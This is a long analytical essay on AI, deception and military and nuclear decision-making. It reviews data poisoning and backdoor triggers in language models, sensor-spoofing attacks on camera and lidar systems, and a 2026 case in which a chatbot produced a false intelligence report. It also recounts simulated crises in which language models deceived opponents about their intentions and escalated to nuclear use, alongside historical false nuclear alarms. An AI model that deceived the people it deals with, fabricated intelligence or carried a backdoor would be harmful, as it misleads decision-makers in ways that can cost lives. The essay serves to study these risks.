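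Chinese military writers also worry about their own systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than 100 Chinese military articles from January 2024 to July 2025. According to one article, AI will "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it, because an enemy could feed the software fake signals, maps and videos. Other writers fear that commanders will overlook explanations that the software does not offer, or that models will make mistakes without enemy interference. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles and also found concern about manipulation. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, and they warn that journal articles may not reflect what Chinese units do.

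A Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, according to Graham and Singer, and *PLA Daily* has called for exercises in which officers learn to overrule bad advice from software. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of Chinese procurement requests by Georgetown University's CSET, recommends that the United States invest in deception in response to China's growing interest in AI-enabled surveillance.

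Bresnick and Probasco argue more generally that as armed forces rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right, with potentially profound consequences for civilians who use it. For example, a navy might falsify ship-tracking data to mislead an enemy's software, but merchant crews, port officials and oil traders also rely on that data.

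Their argument is plausible because much of this data comes from cameras, websites and commercial sensors that are not protected as closely as military secrets. But there is still little public evidence that a commander has made a wrong decision because an enemy corrupted an AI system's data. AI can also produce deceptions, which is central to Geist's argument about nuclear forces.

### Testing models and recording where data came from

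Graham and Singer recommend testing military AI by attacking it regularly, and point to US research programmes on resisting adversarial inputs and detecting backdoors. Such tests are most useful against attacks the testers can imagine. Woo and Lee's comparison suggests that tests should use printed patterns and real cameras, since a purely digital test would have identified the wrong pattern placement as the most dangerous.

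Backdoors are harder to find by testing. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a trigger phrase made the model switch from English to German, but similar phrases did not. A tester who didn't know the exact phrase would probably have found nothing wrong. Testers can look for signs of a backdoor inside the model or try to draw out the behavior it causes, but Souly and colleagues say both methods need more research.

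Records of where data came from help engineers exclude untrusted sources and, after an attack, find all other data from the same source. They are less useful against a lie from a genuine source. A perfect record of Maurin's radio call would have correctly shown that it came from a Ukrainian radio at a known time. Records also do little against a painted aircraft, because the satellite image of it is authentic.

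### Several sensors and coordinated deception

A deception that works on one kind of sensor often fails on another. Zhu and colleagues' clothing looks ordinary in visible light, so a daylight camera beside the thermal one should still detect the wearer. *MEC-Patch* (2026), a study of patches meant to fool both kinds of camera, also notes that attacks that work in one band often fail in another.

The deceiver can respond by fooling both sensors in the same way. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested this on self-driving car software that combines camera images with data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They inserted a false car or pedestrian into each of 400 recorded street scenes, placing the camera image and the lidar points in the same spot. The software accepted the false object in 342 scenes (85.5 per cent), with rates of 88 per cent for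 cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians.

Khan and Hasan edited the data directly, so the experiment assumes that an attacker has already fooled both sensors. On a real road, the attacker would have to synchronise the two false signals to within tens of milliseconds while the car was moving. The 85.5 per cent figure also doesn't show how much the matching camera image contributed, since realistic lidar points alone might have fooled the system.

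Physical objects can also fool several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects deceived both a camera and lidar, and a 2024 study in which researchers attacked camera, lidar and radar with one object. Researchers have studied such attacks much less than attacks on single sensors, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars.

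The earlier example of Bayes' rule shows how much a coordinated deception would matter. There, two independent alarms, each false on 1 quiet day in 100, raised the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 91 per cent. Now suppose that on 1 quiet day in 1,000 an adversary makes both sensors give a false alarm:

chance of two alarms on a quiet day = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

Two alarms now imply only a 47 per cent chance of attack. If the same deception also fools a third sensor of the same quality, an alarm from that sensor raises the figure to just 49 per cent. A much worse sensor that the deception does not affect is more useful. If it detects 90 attacks in 100 and gives false alarms on 10 quiet days in 100, its alarm raises the figure from 47 to 89 per cent.

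Military sensors are often easier to separate than a car's, whose camera and lidar are both within reach of one attacker at the roadside. A satellite, a drone and a listening post may observe the same airfield at different times and from different directions. But Graham and Singer report that Chinese companies already advertise camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures together, as well as full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts. If these products work as advertised, a headquarters that checks a radar image against a thermal one may be comparing two parts of the same deception.

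## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, 2026

AI can also mislead a headquarters without enemy interference. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. CNN revealed this on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the episode.

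### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

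Commanders treated the report as accurate. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to write it and that it was wrong about the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

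The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that an analyst found the error, but the CNN text credits officials who were examining the analyst's work. If the analyst had caught the error, that would be some evidence that users check chatbot output.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell why the chatbot went wrong. The error may have been a *hallucination*, as many reports call it, which is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. Or the chatbot might have misread a real entry on the manifest, or connected a harmless item with an unrelated intercept.

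None of the accounts attributes the false report to an adversary. Data poisoning or planted documents could have produced a similar report, but there is no sign that anyone used them here.

### The checks that failed and the one that worked

The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. The answer needed especially careful checking because the cargo it described is so rare that false reports of it could easily outnumber true ones, as with the hypothetical warning system's alarms in calm times. The analyst may have had good reasons to suspect this ship, which would make a true report more likely, but CNN's sources did not describe any.

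The report's recipients were in a worse position because they did not know that a chatbot was involved. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who read such a report reasonably assume that one person has weighed the sources and another has reviewed the result. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer as it appeared on the screen, at least some recipients would probably have asked where it came from. It is unclear whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out.

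CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had released a strategy to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and warned that pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without checking them enough.

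Officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, later recommended this long-standing practice in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article for the Chinese party-run *Global Times*. Nobody has explained whether the late review was required or whether one careful person happened to ask a question. The officials also had more time than Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who had minutes to judge a missile warning in 1983.

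The same review might not have caught a deliberate deception. The chatbot's mistake was easy to find once somebody checked the underlying evidence, which did not support the report. An adversary who wanted the United States to board that ship could have planted a suspicious manifest and matching radio traffic, so that checking the evidence would have seemed to confirm the report.

### The official response

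The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP also got no immediate answer from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the letter also covered a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. The senators wrote of a "potential" hallucination in the ship case and cited press reports, so their letter does not independently confirm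 CNN's account. No inspector general seems to have published findings since.

Chinese comment was restrained, at least in the *Global Times*. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the paper that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could build these without sharing military models or sensitive data.

### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources used the phrase "almost started a war" and called the report "entirely false". The published facts strongly suggest that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship. Several people described the preparations, and no official has publicly disputed their accounts.

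For the false report to lead to war, US forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force rather than protests or sanctions, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the fighting. Nothing published indicates that Chinese warships were near enough to intervene, or that Beijing knew about the operation. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, but judged that because the error was caught in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources".

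Earlier confrontations over Chinese cargo also ended without fighting. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology and did not get one. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) recounts a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, seized Chinese-made parts that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship continue. It is unclear whether that ship was Chinese, so the comparison is imperfect.

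A boarding in 2026 would still have been riskier than the *Yinhe* dispute. China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993, the United States was already at war in the region, and a boarding party can meet resistance. The facts establish only that the United States came dangerously close to boarding a Chinese ship on false evidence, so the source's claim is best understood as a warning about what might have followed.

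### Why people accept a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a simulated flight task in their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, usually but not always correctly. They missed problems that the computer failed to point out, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments, which were completely reliable. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

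People can also trust machines too little, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both errors in a military setting in their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This let Horowitz and Kahn measure how much the advice influenced them. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

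Knowledge of AI made a large difference, but judgement did not improve steadily with it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

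These results suggest that the most dangerous users may be people who have used chatbots enough to be impressed but have not yet been misled by one. Quickly giving AI to three million people would probably create many such users. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Trained analysts routinely check sources, though they also work to deadlines. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, which may make it more persuasive than a bare label of "friendly" or "hostile".

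Automation bias can explain why the analyst, who knew that the answer came from a machine, accepted it, but not why the officers who later read the report believed it. The officers did not know that AI was involved, so neither bias towards AI nor aversion to it could have affected them. They trusted the intelligence system that normally produces such reports. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had also stated how the analyst reached the conclusion.

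More accurate software might make the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. Intelligence analysis is a different job, but an analyst whose chatbot has been right for months has a similar reason to stop checking its answers.

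### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the ship incident gave false information, and people decided how to respond. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, studied what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

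On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the signal, so Payne could measure deception by comparing the two.

The models deceived each other without being told to. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its signals believable. As the crisis worsened, it often went further than it had signaled. In the terms used for the Normandy landings, this is misleading deception, because it encourages the opponent to be confident in a wrong prediction.

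Payne also built some fog of war into the games. An action could accidentally turn out more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A model facing an unexpectedly severe move had to decide whether it was deliberate, with no way to check.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent of games, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred rarely. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but never chose any, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

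GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was cautious in open-ended games and lost all of them. It was much more willing to escalate in games with a deadline, and won three-quarters of them. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently if the scenario changes slightly.

The percentages describe these simulated games and do not estimate how likely a real crisis is to become nuclear. Twenty-one games between three models are a small sample, and Payne chose the scenarios, the available actions and the frequency of accidents. No lives were at stake, and the models may have been continuing the kind of story found in crisis fiction and strategy books. Their written reasoning may not show what produced their choices. AI companies have since released newer models, which might play differently.

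Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers compare them with known patterns of human reasoning. Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, using older models. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the experts' teams. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the simulated teams could be more aggressive. The experiment did not test whether experts would follow a model's advice. Testing this would require giving real decision-makers a model's recommendations, some of them wrong, during an exercise and recording whether they ask for the evidence behind them.

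## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979–1983

Officers who see a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes to assess it, whereas the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread the intelligence behind the report. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, American or Soviet warning systems reported missiles that did not exist. These false warnings were accidents, caused by test data, a faulty chip and sunlight respectively. The officers on duty could not know at first that the warnings were false, so their reactions are some of the best evidence of what deliberately falsified warnings might do.

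### Two kinds of sensor

The United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites and ground radars. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and a radar detects the missile itself minutes later, once it rises above the horizon. The American term for comparing the two is *dual phenomenology*, because the sensors respond to different physical effects. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 alarms, called it an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

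Comparing infrared and radar data is useful because different things fool the two sensors. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a false warning of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon does not look like a rocket launch to an infrared sensor. Sunlit clouds sometimes do, but they don't produce a radar track of an incoming warhead.

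Alarms from a single sensor were not rare. William Odom, a White House military aide, recorded in a memo that at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon (Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had in fact detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

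Officers at four command posts discussed such detections by telephone conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. If the threat seemed serious, they convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers and could lead to some aircraft taking off for safety. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The final level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

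The main command post, run by the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) inside a mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. The other three were the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. They received NORAD's analysis, as well as data on submarine-launched missiles directly from the satellites and one type of radar.

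### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The false data came from a test scenario that had passed into the live warning display, and it also went automatically to the other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo now public in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

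Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, and neither showed any missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history note, gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

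By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The fighters carried no nuclear weapons, according to *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a State Department cable for briefing NATO allies. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that crews in the Minuteman missile bunkers received a preliminary warning. Brown's and Forden's accounts can both be true if nobody ordered the crews to act on the warning.

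Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overridden a computer's mistake. But NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, and officials had refused for lack of funds. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter within a week that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

A well-known story about this alarm is probably wrong in part. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places the call on 9 November, but Forden says the alarm that day began shortly before 9 a.m. The time and the numbers fit the alarm of 3 June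 1980 better, so Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the two.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles.

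The first error came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the screen at the backup command centre showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. Another memo from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes this error and the two longer alarms that followed.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tanker aircraft and start the engines. The missiles disappeared from the screen, and then 2,020 land-based ones appeared. Twelve minutes after the alarm began, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

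The satellites and radars showed no launches, and the officers could see this on the same boards that showed the false numbers. Brown wrote that they knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the conference and another minute to end SAC's alert. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before an officer stopped it, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

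That flight happened because of a procedure. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew the attack was not real, but calling the conference also triggered the flight. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Coda Story that everyone seemed to realise the data was wrong and still followed the procedure "without seriously questioning what they were getting".

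On 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when false missiles appeared on screens again. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had installed software to recognise the error if it recurred, but the software did not identify it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again and were on alert for 17 minutes.

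The chip probably caused the false warnings, but it does not fully explain them, because extra twos would not produce counts of 9,000 or six missiles. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

Afterwards NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Under a new rule, SAC was to prepare its forces only if NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or if the sensors reported missiles directly, according to a NORAD talking paper by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. GAO, the US government's audit office, put the cost of all repairs after the 1979 and 1980 alarms at more than $16 million.

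Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, while GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The declassified records mostly support the senators, since bomber crews could easily shut their engines off again and senior civilian leaders would have had to order an attack. But neither year's alarms came during an acute military confrontation with Moscow. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have gone further if relations had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm.

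Starting engines can also alert the other side. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, raise their own and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule this out, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm is less well documented. Most of what outsiders know comes from later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, and from *False alarm, nuclear danger*, in which Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out where the satellite and the sun were at the time.

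Petrov ran a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new set of infrared satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning highly reliable, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). More warnings followed until the system showed five missiles.

The satellite, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle. Soviet designers had chosen this angle because light from clouds and snow would have to pass through a great deal of air, which would weaken it. That night, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Forden and colleagues think the reflections were bright enough to be mistaken for rocket exhaust, but they call this a guess because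 nobody recorded the clouds.

Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, mainly because he expected an American attack to involve a massive number of missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the older ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Forden estimates that the incident probably lasted less than ten minutes.

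Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched on the basis of that alarm. Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a launch, and the alert went up the chain automatically. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, and would have ordered the launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the satellite had reported hundreds of missiles. Podvig's account of the procedure is more specific, although in 2000 he and his co-authors had written that the arrangements for authorising a launch were unclear.

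The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different direction. Both satellites used infrared, but their viewing angles were so different that the sun could not dazzle both at once.

Petrov's reasoning would not have shown that the 1979 alarm was false, because it looked like the mass attack that both sides expected. In 1980, the officers had three clues: the sensors had detected no missiles, the missile counts on the displays made no sense, and the counts differed between command posts. An intruder who falsified the data would presumably show every command post the same plausible number of missiles. That would leave only the first clue, which the intruder might also be able to remove.

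### What two alarms are worth

As the earlier examples of Bayes' rule showed, matching alarms are worth much less if one deception can cause both. The loss is greater still in nuclear warning, because a real attack is so unlikely. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is none. These numbers are only illustrative. After one alarm:

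chance of attack = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) = about 1 per cent

If both sensors give an alarm and their errors are independent:

chance of attack = (0.99² × 0.00001) / (0.99² × 0.00001 + 0.001² × 0.99999) = about 91 per cent

Now add a 1 in 10,000 chance that one intrusion is falsifying both sensors. The chance of two false alarms rises from one in a million to about 101 in a million:

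chance of two false alarms = 0.0001 + 0.001² = about 0.000101

Two alarms then imply only about a 9 per cent chance of attack. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possible intrusion, so better sensors would hardly help. Even if they never gave a false alarm by accident, the chance of attack would still be about 9 per cent.

In a crisis, the staff might put both the chance of attack and the chance of such an intrusion at 1 in 100. Two alarms would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack, whereas they would make an attack almost certain if an intrusion were impossible. The chance is about 50 per cent whenever the staff think an intrusion is as likely as an attack, however good the sensors are.

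A source that the intruder cannot reach would again resolve most of this doubt. If a third sensor as good as the other two gave no warning, the 50 per cent probability would fall to about 1 per cent. After 3 June 1980, the command posts began keeping a secure telephone line open so that officers could contradict the computers' warnings by voice. This gave them a similar check, but such a line helps only if the people at each end are looking at different data.

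### A compromised system that stays silent

An intruder could also hide a real attack, the other danger that Cimbala and Lowther described. A warning system is supposed to show nothing when there is no attack, so a silenced sensor looks like a working one. Stuxnet created the same problem for the operators at Natanz by replaying normal readings.

Requiring two sensors to agree makes it easier for an intruder to prevent confirmation of a real attack, because silencing either sensor is enough, whereas faking an attack requires falsifying both. In the example above, a strict rule of agreement cuts false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million but doubles the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed, from 1 per cent to 2, even with no intruder. This is one reason to treat agreement as evidence for people to weigh rather than as an automatic condition. SAC's rule after June 1980 was looser,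 since SAC could still prepare its bombers on direct sensor data without NORAD's endorsement.

The evidence that ended the three false alarms is also weaker if officers suspect that an attacker has silenced a sensor. In the earlier example of a crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 in 100, an alarm from one sensor and silence from the other imply about a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If the staff believe that an attacker would have a 1 in 10 chance of having silenced the second sensor beforehand, the same readings imply a 52 per cent chance. In June 1980, officers were calm because the satellites and radars showed nothing, but they would have had much less reason to be calm if they had feared that someone had hacked the satellites.

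Brown also worried in 1980 that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after officers had established that the data was wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An attacker could create this situation deliberately by sending obvious errors first, so that the staff are looking for a fault when the missiles come. None of the accounts of 1979, 1980 and 1983 describes the rapid loss of trust in all data that the Defense Science Board feared.

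### AI in early warning

AI might be able to reduce several of these problems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes possible uses. Software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for such a system. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. AI could also find broken sensors by looking for unusual readings.

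Judging by the accidents, the last of these seems the most useful. A program that compared the command posts' screens in June 1980 would have found at once that they disagreed. But the software that NORAD installed after 3 June to recognise that fault was slow to do so three days later. A modern program would be far more capable, but it would face faults that its designers had not seen.

Filtering out false tracks would help with ordinary errors but much less with intrusion. If AI made accidental false alarms ten times rarer in the worked example, a single alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. But with the 1 in 10,000 chance of an intrusion that falsifies both sensors, two alarms would still mean only about a 9 per cent chance.

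Agahi also warns that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat. Petrov drew on such context when he asked why anyone would start a war with five missiles. A model could learn to dismiss launches that small, but it would then be wrong about a real attack that began with five missiles.

Developers also have very little data for training a model. They can use missile tests and natural false alarms, and Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena. But nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so examples of one would have to come from simulations like the one that reached NORAD's screens in 1979.

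Agahi's other main concern is excessive reliance on the system's assessments. The example is the US strike in Minab that the senators wanted investigated, which hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. That was a targeting error, so it is only indirect evidence about missile warning. Petrov's case is a closer parallel, because the computer rated a false report highly reliable and he had to contradict it.

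In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, a brief for the Orion Policy Institute, Calabria (2026) argues more broadly against AI in nuclear affairs. Calabria expects AI to make leaders overconfident in a crisis, for example by persuading them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. Calabria also argues that as these systems make fewer routine errors, they may mislead people more convincingly. This is a prediction about future systems, and it concerns the decision to attack more than the reading of a warning. It is consistent with the experiment with recruiters, who paid less attention when their AI was better.

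The risk would depend largely on what the AI shows officers. In June 1980 they could see the sensor readings beside the false missile counts, and could tell from the contradiction that the counts were wrong. A system that merged everything into one figure, such as a 90 per cent chance of attack, could hide such a contradiction. Telephoning NORAD would not help either if NORAD could not explain how the software had reached the figure. An AI that checked the sensors for faults and left the original readings on the screen would be less risky, though it would save less time.

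Supporters of AI in early warning value the time it could give leaders, who have very little in which to decide. In a June 1980 memo to Brzezinski, Odom proposed another way to gain time (Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*). He wanted the United States to be able to ride out a very large attack, including one on its command network, and still respond under the president's control. The president would not then have to decide in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD", and a false warning would matter much less. This requires weapons and command links that an attacker cannot destroy first.

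## Geist's argument that deception protects nuclear forces

A country can ride out a nuclear attack, as Odom wanted the United States to do, only if enough of its weapons survive. Most nuclear-armed states try to ensure this by putting missiles on trucks or in submarines, so that an attacker does not know where to aim. Many strategists expect AI to find these weapons, but Edward Geist, a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will do more to hide them and that nuclear deterrence can therefore last.

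### Why hidden missiles might become easy to find

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made an influential case for the opposite view, which they summarise in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in reinforced silos, for example), hiding them, and building enough that some would survive. Lieber and Press argue that all three protections are weakening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90 per cent chance. With silos more vulnerable and arsenals smaller than in the Cold War, states depended more on concealment, just as sensors were improving.

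Lieber and Press use the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, to show how sensors have changed. Aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq, according to RAND figures cited by the Atlantic Council. Coalition forces saw 42 of the 88 launches, but aircraft got close enough to release weapons only eight times, and nobody confirmed that any launcher was destroyed. Lieber and Press think the United States would now do better with radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that send data to commanders much faster. Speed would matter greatly because the Scud launchers usually escaped even after a launch revealed their position.

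Submarines were vulnerable long before modern AI. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea.

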